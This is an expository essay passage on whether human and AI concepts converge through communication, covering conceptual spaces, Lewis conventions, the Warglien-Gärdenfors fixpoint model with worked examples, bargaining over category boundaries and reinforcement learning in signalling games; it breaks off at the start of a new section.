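# Do AI concepts come to match human concepts through successful communication?

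## Concepts, conventions and three kinds of agreement

People use concepts to sort the world and share those concepts mostly through words. How two speakers come to mean the same thing by a word is an old problem in philosophy and cognitive science, since neither can look into the other's mind. One family of theories holds that shared meaning arises as speakers adjust to each other until communication works. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, treat meaning as a mapping between the conceptual worlds of individual speakers, whereas other accounts map language onto the world. They call the result a "meeting of minds", in which the partners' representations are compatible enough for the purpose of their communication.

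The same problem now comes up between people and AI systems. A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A multimodal model also handles images, sound or other data. One kind, the vision-language model, learns from pictures and text together. Because these systems produce fluent English, people can easily assume that the systems' words cover the same things as their own.

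For colour words, they don't quite. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, gave six small vision-language models patches of plain colour to name. One of them, GLM4.1V, answered "blue" across a wide run of shades for which people have separate names. That alone could just be a small vocabulary, since somebody who says "navy" would usually accept "blue" as well. The scores are a better sign. On 111 saturated, typical colours the models' names matched people's 83 to 100 percent of the time. On the full set of 330, which adds the muted and in-between shades, the match fell to between 64 and 83 percent. (The yardstick for the full set was a pair of computational models of colour naming, not people's own answers, so part of the drop may belong to the yardstick.)

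People disagree about colours too, and in the same places. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) describes earlier research that found strong agreement on names in some regions of colour space and weak agreement along the boundaries between them. A mismatch at the boundaries is therefore interesting only if it is larger than the mismatch among people. That comparison can be awkward, as it is for probability words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 language models place eleven such words on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The order of the words was the same, but "possible" was at about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. Hardly anyone may actually mean 37, because human answers split into one group near zero and another near fifty, and the models' figure is close to the second group's.

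A user and a chatbot could both call an outcome "possible" for months without finding out whether they mean the same thing by it. If a person and an AI system keep communicating successfully, do their concepts come to match, or only their words?

### Concepts as regions of a space

In *Concepts*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. They say it is fairly uncontroversial that people need concepts to categorize, infer, remember, learn and decide. Scholars still disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. A category is the set of things to which a concept applies. For example, Ana's concept of warm water is something in her head, and the category is all the water she would count as warm.

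Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, proposed a geometric account of concepts. In a conceptual space, objects are points, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. The axes are quality dimensions, such as hue, weight or brightness. In *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, Williams ties these dimensions to how people judge stimuli to be alike or different. Colour has three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), while temperature has only one, which makes it an easier example.

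Suppose Ana describes tap water as cold, warm or hot. Her most typical cold water is at 10 °C, her most typical warm water at 35 °C and her most typical hot water at 60 °C. These three points are the prototypes of her concepts. For water at any other temperature, she uses the word whose prototype is nearest, so her boundaries fall halfway between neighbouring prototypes, at 22.5 °C and 47.5 °C. A division of a space that assigns every point to its nearest prototype is called a Voronoi tessellation. Its advantage is that Ana needs to remember only three points to choose a word for any temperature.

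It also produces regions of a particular shape. A region is convex if it contains every point lying between any two of its points: if water at 50 and water at 70 are both hot, so is water at 60. Under ordinary straight-line distance, Voronoi regions are always convex, and the reason takes one line of algebra. A point x goes to prototype p and not to prototype q when

|x − p|² < |x − q|².

When this is multiplied out, the |x|² terms cancel and the rest is linear in x, so the boundary between two prototypes is straight. Each region is what remains after several straight cuts, so it is convex, meaning it has no dents.

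The cancellation assumes that distance is Euclidean and that every prototype counts equally. If Ana halved distances from "hot", the |x|² terms would remain, and in a space of two or more dimensions the boundary would curve around one prototype, leaving the other with a non-convex region. So convexity is a substantive claim about minds. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández Conde objects that some of the properties Gärdenfors treats as convex are not, and that convex properties can combine into a non-convex concept. He would keep the spaces but weaken the convexity requirement. Warglien and Gärdenfors rely on convex concepts in their mathematical argument that two minds can reach a fixpoint, a state that further exchange leaves unchanged.

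### Conventions and success

The sound "hot" is an arbitrary label for water at 60 degrees. The standard account of how a community settles on one sound comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969). Lewis began with coordination problems, in which each person wants to fit in with what the others do and more than one way of fitting in would work. One of his examples is a dropped telephone call. If both people call back, they get a busy line, and if both wait, the call doesn't resume. It works for either person to call back, as long as the other waits. Once a pair has solved the problem one way, each has a reason to expect the same solution next time, and that expectation is enough to keep the practice going.

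A convention, on this account, is a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring problem of this sort. Nearly everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and each prefers to follow it given that the others do. There must also be an alternative that people would have been content to follow if the others had followed it, and all of this must be common knowledge. No one has to have proposed the arrangement or agreed to it aloud, so the account avoids an old objection to treating language as conventional, that people could hardly have agreed on their first language by discussing it.

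Lewis applied the idea to meaning through signalling games. In the smallest one, the first player sees whether a jug holds hot or cold water and raises a red or a blue flag. The second player sees only the flag and fetches a teapot or a glass. The first player has four possible rules for turning water into flags, and the second has four for turning flags into actions, which makes sixteen combinations. Two succeed every time (red for hot and blue for cold, or the reverse, with the second player reading the flags accordingly). Two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time if hot and cold jugs are equally common. Red means "hot" once the players settle on the first of the two perfect combinations and each keeps to it because the other does.

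Lewis's players are given their two states, so both already divide water into hot and cold at the same temperature. Their convention settles only which flag goes with which state. Ana and a machine might differ on where one state stops and the other begins, which the convention does not settle.

The usual experiment for studying these questions is the reference game, in which one player describes a target and the other tries to pick it out from several items. In general, communication succeeds when the hearer does what the exchange was for. The reference game makes this exact by counting an exchange as successful when the hearer chooses the target. The hearer can also do this by luck, with a one in four chance when there are four items, or because both players' concepts happen to single out the same item, even if their concepts differ.

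### Label, category and similarity

Suppose Ana has an AI kitchen assistant that measures water and talks about it. They have discussed water at 10, 35, 60 and 70 degrees, and both used the same word for each temperature. This is label agreement: the partners use the same word for the items they have talked about. Now suppose the assistant's prototype for "hot" is 50 degrees, while Ana's is 60. The assistant's boundary between warm and hot is 42.5 degrees, five degrees below Ana's. They still use the same words for the original four temperatures, so a reference game played with those four glasses would succeed. But Ana would call a glass of water at 45 degrees "warm", and the assistant would call it "hot". They have label agreement without category agreement, which requires partners to draw the boundary of a word in the same place, including for items they have never discussed.

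If the assistant's prototype moves to 60, the boundaries coincide everywhere, but Ana and the assistant may still judge similarity differently. Suppose the assistant's internal scale tracks the risk of a scald, so that it rates water at 50 and water at 70 as practically the same, and water at 46 and water at 49 as far apart. Ana would say the opposite in both cases. Partners have similarity agreement when they judge the same things to be alike, whatever words they use. Ana and the assistant lack it, even though they would never disagree about "warm" or "hot". This difference can cause a misunderstanding when one of them needs a new word. If Ana points to a glass at 50 degrees and says that water like this is right for yeast, the assistant may take her remark to apply to water up to 70 degrees.

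Two speakers can also agree on which things are similar without drawing the same boundaries or using the same words. In the first version of the story, Ana and the assistant could have had exactly the same sense of which waters were alike, yet they drew one boundary differently. A Finnish speaker could match Ana on similarity and on every boundary without sharing any of her words.

Each kind of agreement needs its own test. Agreement on labels can be tested with items the partners have already discussed, but testing agreement on categories requires them to name new items, preferably near category boundaries. Agreement on similarity can be tested without category names, as in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025). Vision-language models judged how similar pairs of natural objects were, and multidimensional scaling turned the judgments into a map that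 places similar objects close together. The map's axes corresponded strongly to the main axes of human perceptual space. A standard model of how people categorize by comparison with remembered examples predicted people's classifications more accurately with this map than with one made from human judgments. This match did not come from conversation with those people, so some agreement on similarity can evidently exist before partners communicate. Any claim that communication produces such agreement has to subtract the agreement that already existed.

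Emotion words are a case where people and language models agree broadly but differ in the finer structure. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), 72 Americans and eight language models rated everyday scenes on 17 questions, such as how pleasant the situation was. The 270 scenes covered 15 emotions, and each prompt named the emotion felt. The overall geometry of the ratings was broadly similar for people and models, but the models put instances of the same emotion closer together, and different emotions further apart, than people did. Some of the human spread may be noise, because each scene got fewer than four usable ratings per question on average, although the differences between individuals held up when the researchers split the scenes in half. Because nobody had to decide which emotion a scene showed, the study didn't directly measure the boundaries between emotions. But its results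 give a reason to expect trouble with mixed cases, such as an evening that is partly sad and partly a relief, which a tightly packed category would leave out.

### Why the question came up for AI

The worry about AI began with concepts that matter more than "warm", such as well-being and rights. Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* (2015) that an advanced system may have to act on such fuzzy concepts, which no one can define formally. He proposed that the system learn them as people do. Evidence suggested to him that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms, so a machine built on similar ones might arrive at similar concepts. In the comments on *My new paper*, the forum post that announced the work, a reader compared this to teaching someone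 about the moon by pointing at it instead of describing it, and Sotala said that was basically what he meant.

He listed four obstacles: human thought is embodied, it carries vestiges of evolution, concepts are social, and researchers need a way to compare the representations in a brain with those in a machine. The social obstacle bears most directly on communication, because if part of a concept lies in how a community uses a word, copying the brain's learning rules will not supply that part. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) found a small example in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*. They asked 325 people to pick the best match for a word from a board of 480 colours. The mostly Spanish-speaking players overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor". Real tractors are typically green or red, but a popular Spanish song is about a yellow one. The 162 vision-language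 models tested on the same board matched people's choices well for foods and plants, but diverged from them for abstract, subjective and pop-culture words.

Perhaps none of this engineering is necessary. In *Concept Safety* (2015), Sotala raised the possibility that for a given task and a given kind of data, there is one best way to organize the data, which any good learner will find, whatever the learner is made of. A commenter replied that this followed from the notion of an optimum. Sotala answered that the match with human concepts needs two further assumptions: that the same organization is best for both living cells and digital computers, and that the brain evolved close to it. He doubted that the first was literally true. He thought the second depended on the domain, and was plausible for combining sight with touch but much less so for abstract mathematics.

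Sotala's next project started from a stronger premise. According to the project summary that Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, a system must understand human values to respect them, and it must have similar concepts to understand them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, generalized this premise, arguing that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align their values. They borrow an example from developmental psychology. A young child believes that a tall glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may care equally about fair shares and still be unable to agree on one, because only the adult has the concept of volume.

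Rane and colleagues describe AI failures in which people and a system used the same label for different concepts. One image classifier had learned to associate "wolf" with the snow in the background of wolf pictures. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, which Rane and colleagues attribute to a concept of crossing that did not include jaywalkers. Tests using only typical examples would not have revealed either mismatch.

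This connects to a thought experiment by W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a temporal stage of a rabbit or an undetached part of one, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three equally well. Rane and colleagues conclude that competent language use is not sufficient evidence of mutual understanding, and that the test should be a shared conceptual structure. This standard is stricter than a meeting of minds, which requires only compatibility for the purpose at hand. One could object that people don't meet it either. Rane and colleagues partly concede this, since one person's typical apple may be red and sweet and another's green and tart, yet the two can still communicate. They say experiments should determine how much overlap people actually have, and that an AI system should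 have to reach at least that much.

Their position paper reports no experiment, but its claim that people refine their concepts by interacting can be tested experimentally. For example, someone picturing a red apple switches easily on hearing that the conversation is about a green one, and partners who misunderstand each other adapt until they understand. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to do the same. The closest existing practice they found was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a system's outputs and developers train the system towards the highly ranked ones. This training acts on behaviour, and they could not say how much it affects the system's concepts, or whether it encourages human-like concepts at all.

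## The fixpoint model of a meeting of minds

Rane and colleagues assume that partners who misunderstand each other can adapt until they understand. Whether such an understanding always exists is partly a mathematical question, and Warglien and Gärdenfors answer it with a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1910. They assume little about the partners, who may start with different concepts and even different quality dimensions, so they can prove only a modest result.

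### Two spaces and one function

Ana's space, C1, contains every state of mind she could be in about the matter under discussion, and her partner's space, C2, contains every state her partner could be in. A pair of states (x1, x2) is a single point in the product space C = C1 × C2. If each partner's space is a line segment, the product is a rectangle, and one point in the rectangle represents both partners' current states.

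Talking moves that point. Ana can't give her partner x1 directly, so she uses an expression function, from C1 to L, to pick an expression in a language L. Her partner turns the expression into a state using an interpretation function, from L to C2. Together, these steps change (x1, x2) into (x1, y2), where only the hearer's state is new. (Warglien and Gärdenfors add in a footnote that Ana's state changes a little too, since she now expects something of the hearer.) When the partner answers, the same steps run in the other direction, and (x1, y2) becomes (y1, y2). The semantic reaction function f, from C to C, maps the partners' states before the full exchange to their states after it.

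A fixpoint is a pair of states x* for which f(x*) = x*, meaning that an exchange between the partners leaves both of their states unchanged. In the simplest case, a child points at something until an adult is looking at it. Warglien and Gärdenfors compare the general case to two bargainers who shake hands on a contract but may later find that they read its terms differently.

Brouwer's theorem states that a continuous map of a non-empty, compact, convex set into itself has at least one fixpoint. In spaces like these, a compact set is bounded and includes its edge. Continuity means that a small enough change in the partners' states before a round makes only a small change in their states after it.

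The proof is short on the segment from 0 to 1. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, f(x) − x is zero or positive at x = 0 and zero or negative at x = 1. Because f is continuous, f(x) − x must equal zero somewhere on the segment, and at that point f(x) = x. The proof is much harder in higher dimensions, but the conclusion is the same. The product of compact convex sets is also compact and convex, so the result covers any two partners, or a whole group.

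A fixpoint is no longer guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. On the endless number line, f(x) = x + 1 moves every point. On a segment that lacks its endpoint 0, f(x) = x/2 moves every point towards 0, which isn't in the segment. On a ring, a quarter turn moves every point. Hues form a ring, so if two partners' habits shift any hue they discuss a quarter of the way round the colour circle, they can't settle on a hue. Adding saturation turns the ring into a disc with grey at its centre. The theorem then applies, and the quarter turn's only fixpoint is grey. The theorem therefore guarantees these partners a meeting of minds, but only at grey, which has no hue.

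### An agreement ten degrees apart

Suppose Ana and her kitchen assistant are discussing the water for washing up. Let 0 stand for 0 °C and 1 for 100 °C, let x1 be the temperature Ana has in mind, and let x2 be the assistant's target. Left to herself Ana would use water at 25 °C, while the assistant's default is 60 °C. After each message, Ana's new figure is 60 percent what she has just heard and 40 percent her own habit. The assistant weights her figure and its default equally. This gives

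x1 = 0.6·x2 + 0.1

x2 = 0.5·x1 + 0.3

We assume for now that they can convey any temperature exactly. Ana opens with 0.25. The assistant moves to 0.425, Ana to 0.355, the assistant to 0.4775 and Ana to 0.3865. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x1 = 0.3·x1 + 0.28, so they converge to x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.5. Each round reduces Ana's distance from 0.4 to three tenths of what it was. They would have converged to the same values if she had opened with 90 degrees.

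So the conversation comes to rest with Ana at 40 degrees and the assistant at 50, and no amount of further talk along these lines will move either of them. What keeps them apart is that each gives some weight to a private starting point. If a is the weight Ana gives to the assistant's figure and b the weight the assistant gives to hers, the share of the original gap that survives is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − ab).

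Here that is 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percent, so the gap shrank from 35 degrees to 10. It closes completely only if one of them adopts the other's figure.

A ten-degree difference hardly matters for washing plates, though it would for a baby's bath. Warglien and Gärdenfors define a meeting of minds by the goals of the conversation, but their equation, f(x*) = x*, doesn't include those goals. They acknowledge part of this problem, writing that partners can reach a fixpoint without getting the best result for their purpose, and that reality enters the theory only through the consequences of getting things wrong.

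They give the example of a small child who confuses age with height. Her mother tells her that some adult is older than a certain adolescent. The child takes this to mean taller, and nods. Their states of mind then stop changing, and the mother believes that her daughter has understood. Nothing in the conversation distinguishes this state from real understanding until the adolescent, who is tall, turns up.

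### Existing is not arriving

Now suppose that the assistant adopts whatever figure Ana gives, while Ana, on hearing her own figure come back, decides it was too extreme and swings equally far to the other side of 50 degrees:

x2 = x1

x1 = 1 − x2

The fixpoint the theorem guarantees is 0.5 for both. But if Ana starts at 0.9, the assistant moves to 0.9, Ana to 0.1, the assistant to 0.1 and Ana back to 0.9, and the cycle repeats forever. They reach the fixpoint only if Ana starts at 0.5.

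Partners can also have too many fixpoints. If each adopts the other's temperature, every shared temperature is a fixpoint, and they end up at the one the first speaker started with. Gärdenfors and Warglien, in *Cooperation, Conceptual Spaces and the Evolution of Semantics*, an earlier version of the theory, admit that we can learn little from Brouwer's result about what a fixpoint contains or how partners reach it. They also describe simulations by Hutchins in which several networks, each representing a person, pass their activation to one another and settle on a shared interpretation of noisy signals. That interpretation can be false, and in many runs it was a form of groupthink.

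The later paper does contain an argument for arrival. Conversation narrows things down, because every assertion that the hearer accepts rules something out. Warglien and Gärdenfors express this as a condition on the range of f, the set of states in which a round can end:

f(C) ⊇ f²(C) ⊇ f³(C) ⊇ …

Here f² means two rounds, f³ three, and each set contains the next. If C is compact, f is continuous and the sets never shrink to nothing, then there is a compact set K for which f(K) = K. They connect the condition with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Being informative corresponds to the sets shrinking, and not saying false things corresponds to the sets never shrinking to nothing. They conclude that convergence is intuitively unavoidable.

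The sets are nested whether or not the conversation goes well. Since f maps C into C, f(C) lies inside C. Applying f to both sets shows that f²(C) lies inside f(C), and the same holds at every later step. Every reaction function therefore meets the condition, including the one that sends Ana back and forth between 0.1 and 0.9. In her case, the range shrinks from a square to a diagonal line in the first round and then stops shrinking. K can be that whole line or just the two states between which the pair alternates. The equation f(K) = K means that K as a whole does not change under f, but the partners may keep moving within it forever.

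A conversation is sure to converge on a fixpoint if each round is a contraction, in the sense of the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach. A map is a contraction if there is some number k below 1 such that applying the map to any two points leaves them at most k times as far apart as they were. Banach proved that a contraction on a space with no missing points has exactly one fixpoint, and that repeating the map leads there from any start. In the first washing-up conversation, a full round leaves any two opening figures from Ana 0.3 times as far apart as they were. In the conversation that cycles, the factor is exactly 1.

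Banach's theorem requires neither convexity nor compactness. If conversations converge because partners reduce the differences between them, then convergence depends on how strongly each partner reacts to the other, not on the shape of their concepts. The strength of these reactions would have to be measured in people and in particular machines.

A fixpoint can also exist when one or both partners ignore the other. Suppose the assistant's target stays at 0.6 whatever Ana tells it. Her rule then takes her to 0.46, and (0.46, 0.6) is a fixpoint even though only she has adapted. If both partners ignore each other, every pair of states is a fixpoint, including the 25 and 60 degrees with which they started. Few people would call that a meeting of minds. Warglien and Gärdenfors's verbal definition excludes this case whenever the goal requires real coordination, but their equation doesn't. A fixpoint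 is therefore poor evidence of understanding without a separate test of success, such as whether the hearer in a reference game picked the right object.

### The problem that words are discrete

Up to now Ana could convey any temperature exactly. In reality her expression function leads to a finite list of words, and a continuous function from an interval to a finite list has to be constant, which would mean that she used the same word whatever she had in mind. Once she uses two words, there is a jump somewhere. Say she calls water "cool" below 50 degrees and "hot" from 50 upwards, and that a round of talk leaves her at 80 degrees in the first case and at 20 in the second:

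f(x) = 0.8 if x is below 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise.

Only 0.8 and 0.2 could be fixpoints, since f takes no other values. But f maps each to the other, so this pair has no fixpoint. Swapping the two values would give it two fixpoints. With bare words, whether there is a fixpoint to converge on depends on the details, and Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee one.

Warglien and Gärdenfors recognize the problem and address it with another result from topology, the simplicial approximation theorem. A simplex is a line segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions, and triangulating a space means dividing it into simplexes. A simplicial map sends corners to corners and maps the points between them proportionally. According to the theorem, a simplicial map can approximate any continuous map between two triangulated spaces, provided the simplexes are small enough.

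They propose dividing the space into triangles with the prototypes at the corners. Drawing a line between every two prototypes whose Voronoi regions touch normally produces these triangles. Each prototype has its word, so the partners need to remember only which word goes with which prototype and can work out the rest.

In the earlier kitchen example, Ana's prototypes for "warm" and "hot" are 35 and 60 degrees, and the assistant's are 35 and 50. The word "warm" therefore maps 35 to 35, and "hot" maps 60 to 50. Interpolating between these two points gives a continuous map for the temperatures in between. For example, water at 50 degrees is three fifths of the way from Ana's warm to her hot, so it maps to 44, which is three fifths of the way from 35 to 50.

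But the map needs the three fifths as well as the words. If Ana just says "hot", the assistant gets the corner, 50 degrees, whether she was thinking of 50 or 59. To convey the rest, she has to say "nearly hot" or use her hands or tone of voice. Warglien and Gärdenfors count gesture, intonation and context among the resources of conversation. They also note that speakers can combine words to be more specific, as when a policeman directs a tourist to the yellow building with a large iron gate to the right of the post office. So their answer works well for rich conversation, but much less well for partners who exchange single labels.

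A weaker result holds even for labels. If an exchange in words always ends within some distance ε of where a continuous reaction function would have taken the partners, then at that function's fixpoint the exchange moves them by at most ε. This is useless for the two-word example, because no continuous function can stay closer than 0.3 to both sides of the jump, so the result guarantees only that some state shifts by no more than 30 degrees. Ten evenly spaced words would reduce this to 5 degrees for the pair that cycled, which might be precise enough for washing up. In a three-dimensional space, though, ten steps on each dimension already require a thousand words. Warglien and Gärdenfors reply that human categories come in several levels of detail, and that speakers can refine just the part of the space they are talking about.

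Using the prototypes' positions as the states also avoids the jump, as the linguists Jäger and van Rooij do in a colour game. The number of words is fixed, but a prototype can shift by any small amount. These states are arguably better for studying whether concepts come to match in the long run, because they describe what a word means to each partner rather than what either has in mind at one moment.

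### What has to be convex

The theorem leads Warglien and Gärdenfors to conjecture that concepts are convex because convex concepts make communication easy, just as wheels are round because round wheels roll well. They would expect people to see even a non-convex world through "convex spectacles". Gärdenfors's *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language* (2024) still treats convexity as a constraint on what words can mean.

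The theorem doesn't support this directly. It requires the whole space to be convex, and Ana's temperature scale is an interval however she divides it up. Suppose she has a concept of water unfit for a baby, which covers temperatures below 30 degrees and above 40. That concept is in two pieces, so it isn't convex. But her space is still the interval from 0 to 1, so Brouwer's theorem still applies.

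On a more charitable reading, once both partners have accepted that the water is to be "hot", the rest of the conversation takes place inside the region for "hot", and the theorem applies to that region. If the region had a gap, the partners could keep jumping from one side to the other and never settle. Here the convexity of the concept does help to guarantee a fixpoint, although a weaker condition would be enough. Any region that can be bent and stretched into a convex one without tearing or gluing, such as a crescent, has the same guarantee. Warglien and Gärdenfors say in a footnote that they don't consider convexity necessary for a fixpoint, and that they mean the argument as an inference to the best explanation. But crescents and two-piece concepts are also candidates, and it is hard to see why their explanation would be the best.

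Hernández Conde disputes the link with communication on different grounds. Gärdenfors had cited evolutionary models by Jäger in which language use led to convex categories. Hernández Conde objects that these models assume Euclidean distance, which guarantees convex categories, so their results can't count as evidence that categories are convex. He also doubts the assumption itself. Euclidean distance adds up the squares of the differences on each dimension, but in one experiment on dimensions that people perceive as a unit, the best-fitting exponent was 1.7 instead of 2. That difference is enough to curve the boundaries between categories and make some regions slightly non-convex. These objections don't affect the fixpoints, which don't depend on those boundaries.

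### Bargaining over a boundary

LiCalzi and Maagli (2015), in *Bargaining over a common categorisation*, call the fixpoint approach "merely existential" because it gives no insight into which agreement the partners will reach. They replace it with a game that has a definite outcome.

Two players, Primus and Secunda, have each divided the same disc into Left and Right with a straight cut. They agree about the leftmost and rightmost points, but their cuts differ, and they must end up with one common cut. Primus chooses its upper end and Secunda its lower end. They choose at the same time, and each must pick a point between the corresponding ends of the two original cuts. Each player wants to move from their own cut to the common one with as small an area as possible changing its label.

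If the original cuts don't cross, one player calls the single strip between them Left and the other calls it Right. Any part of the strip that one player wins, the other loses. LiCalzi and Maagli prove that neither player will then concede anything, so the common cut runs from Primus's own upper end to Secunda's own lower end. The player who controls the longer stretch of the rim tends to do better.

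If the cuts do cross, stubbornness becomes risky, because a player who clings to one end can lose heavily on the other side of the crossing. LiCalzi and Maagli solve the case in which both cuts pass through the centre of the disc. Both players now give way, but not far enough. When the cuts cross at right angles, each player moves 22.5 degrees along the rim under their formula, although halfway would be 45. The common cut then misses the centre, and a sliver that both players had called Left, a little under 5 percent of the disc, becomes Right. LiCalzi and Maagli call this a retraction of consensus. Both players are also worse off than if they had gone halfway, because the common cut contradicts each of them over about 30 percent of the disc instead of 25 percent.

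So partners who bargain can give up something they already agreed on. The fixpoint theorem doesn't show this possibility, which matters for anyone who assumes that talking can only bring concepts closer. The model doesn't establish how often this happens in practice, because it assumes that each player knows exactly where the other's cut runs, that neither can walk away, and that they must agree on categories at the end. LiCalzi and Maagli say that they have left out context, vagueness and changes in vocabulary over time.

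In another model, from Warglien and Gärdenfors's *Meaning Negotiation*, the partners can refuse to agree. Two people have different ideas of a strong beer, each represented by a preferred point in a space whose dimensions are bitterness and alcohol. Each person finds a proposal less attractive the further it lies from their own point, and beyond a certain distance would rather disagree than give in. The meanings each would accept therefore form a circle around their preferred point, and the two can agree wherever the circles overlap. Sensible agreements lie on the straight line between the preferred points, because anywhere else both people could do better.

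The point they choose on the line depends on which partner would lose less if they failed to agree. Suppose they are discussing only alcohol. One drinker thinks a strong beer has 6 percent, the other says 9, and each will accept anything up to 2 points away, so they can agree on anything from 7 to 8. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard solution from game theory, picks the point where the product of the partners' gains is largest. If each partner's gain falls at a steady rate with distance from their own position, that point is 7.5. If the second drinker will accept only 1.5 points of difference, it moves to 7.75, closer to what the less flexible partner wanted. When the circles don't overlap at all, Warglien and Gärdenfors suggest that the partners may still agree about alcohol and leave bitterness open, change how much weight each dimension carries, or find a metaphor that brings their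 positions closer together.

Warglien and Gärdenfors cite some evidence that stubbornness helps in conversation too. In a 2007 experiment by Selten and Warglien, pairs of people had to invent a common code for a set of objects, and players who showed early on that they wouldn't budge had a decisive advantage in imposing their own code. Brennan found in 1996 that people talking to a computer interface tended to give in and use its vocabulary. Warglien and Gärdenfors call the machine "credibly stubborn". Using the machine's words is agreement on labels, so Brennan's result by itself doesn't show whether anyone's concepts changed.

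### A person and a machine

The fixpoint argument works the same way if C1 is Ana's space and C2 is a language model's. The two spaces can differ in their dimensions and in how many they have. Warglien and Gärdenfors expect such differences even between people. They cite a 1987 experiment in which Garrod and Anderson had pairs of players find each other in a computer maze while talking. The players pictured the maze differently, but over time their descriptions became compatible without becoming identical, much as two underground maps can differ in style and still show the stations in the same order.

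Brouwer's theorem applies to an AI system only if its conditions hold there, and each of them is an open question. Someone would have to show that the system's possible states form a compact convex set and that its responses are continuous. If a slight rewording of a request can flip the system's answer, its responses are not continuous and the theorem does not apply.

The theory also takes the dimensions as given. Mapping Ignorance's *Meaning and the meeting of minds*, a commentary on the model, objects that dimensions such as hue or weight look like concepts themselves, so the theory assumes something it ought to explain. A reader replied that the lowest level would consist of what machine learning researchers call features, which are patterns in sensory data. That may be right, but a network and a person could have learned different features, and the model gives no reason to expect them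 to match.

Warglien and Gärdenfors interpret continuity as the preservation of similarity, because it requires points that are close together for one partner to correspond to points that are close together for the other. The model therefore assumes some similarity agreement, so communication doesn't produce that part. This agreement is weak, however. For example, the assistant's scald-risk scale is a continuous stretching of Ana's, so the two can still have a fixpoint, where they could differ about which waters are alike.

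The model therefore predicts that a person and an AI system can have compatible states however different they are internally, and that they will reach such a state if each damps the other's differences. It doesn't predict that their concepts will be identical, so Ana can stay at 40 degrees and the assistant at 50 as long as the plates come out clean.

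## How success and failure settle on a common word

The fixpoint model assumes how partners react to each other. In the washing-up example, it assumes that Ana moves 60 percent of the way towards her assistant's figure. Learning rules instead specify what a speaker changes after an exchange works or fails, and the reactions follow from that. Two simple rules can bring partners to a common word, although under one of them the partners sometimes get stuck before they reach one.

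### A ball for every success

The players in Lewis's signalling game with the jugs and flags keep to a convention because each expects the other to do so. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted to find the simplest mechanism that would lead players to a convention. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies players who remember only their own past rewards. They choose each action with a probability proportional to the rewards it has brought so far, a rule that psychologists call Herrnstein's matching law. Recent work such as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still explains the rule with urns.

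The first player has one urn for hot jugs and one for cold jugs, each holding a red ball and a blue ball. The second player has one urn for each flag, each holding a teapot ball and a glass ball. In every round, each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the second player fetches the right vessel, each player adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. After a failure, they add nothing.

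Suppose the first jug is hot, and the players draw red and teapot. The hot urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the probability of a red flag for a hot jug rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of a teapot after a red flag rises by the same amount.

This makes hot jugs easier and cold ones temporarily harder. The chance of success with another hot jug is now

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18,

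or about 61 percent, while for a cold jug it has dropped from 50 percent to 5/12, about 42 percent. The average has gone up, but only from 50 to a little over 51 percent. The cold urn will now tend to drift towards blue, though. If the first player raises red for a cold jug, the second fetches a glass only a third of the time, compared with half the time for blue. Blue is therefore likelier to earn the next ball in the cold urn, without either player having noticed that red is taken.

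Early luck has a large effect because each new ball matters less than the one before. A run of successes raises red's share of the hot urn from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, but once an urn holds a hundred balls, one more changes a color's share by less than a percentage point.

Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that the players end up with a perfect signalling system when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Hu and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of states and signals. They found that the chance of success still rises on average as the players learn, but it can level off well short of 100 percent.

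Suppose the game also includes lukewarm water, a third vessel and a green flag, and the players have drifted into using red for both hot and lukewarm jugs, and either blue or green for cold ones. This is partial pooling, in which one signal covers several states. The second player always gets cold jugs right but has to guess after a red flag, so the pair succeeds two thirds of the time if the three kinds of jug are equally common. Using green just for lukewarm water would fix this, but both players would have to switch together. If the first player switches alone, the second fetches a glass for cold water, the exchange fails, and no ball goes in to make another attempt more likely.

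Hu and colleagues prove that learning can end in any arrangement of this kind, provided that each linked group contains only one state (cold, with its two flags) or only one signal (red, with its two states). The players then succeed only a finite number of times with pairings of state and signal outside the arrangement. The theorem shows that the probability of this outcome is above zero but doesn't give its size, so it doesn't establish how often partners get stuck.

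Ordinary words also pool states, since "warm" covers many temperatures. But a pool in this game need not resemble a region of a conceptual space, because its states have no distances between them. When the jug is ice-cold, fetching the vessel for boiling water counts as the same failure as fetching the one for lukewarm water. The red flag could therefore just as easily have come to cover both hot and cold jugs, with two other flags used only for the lukewarm jugs in between.

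### Learning a word from a failure

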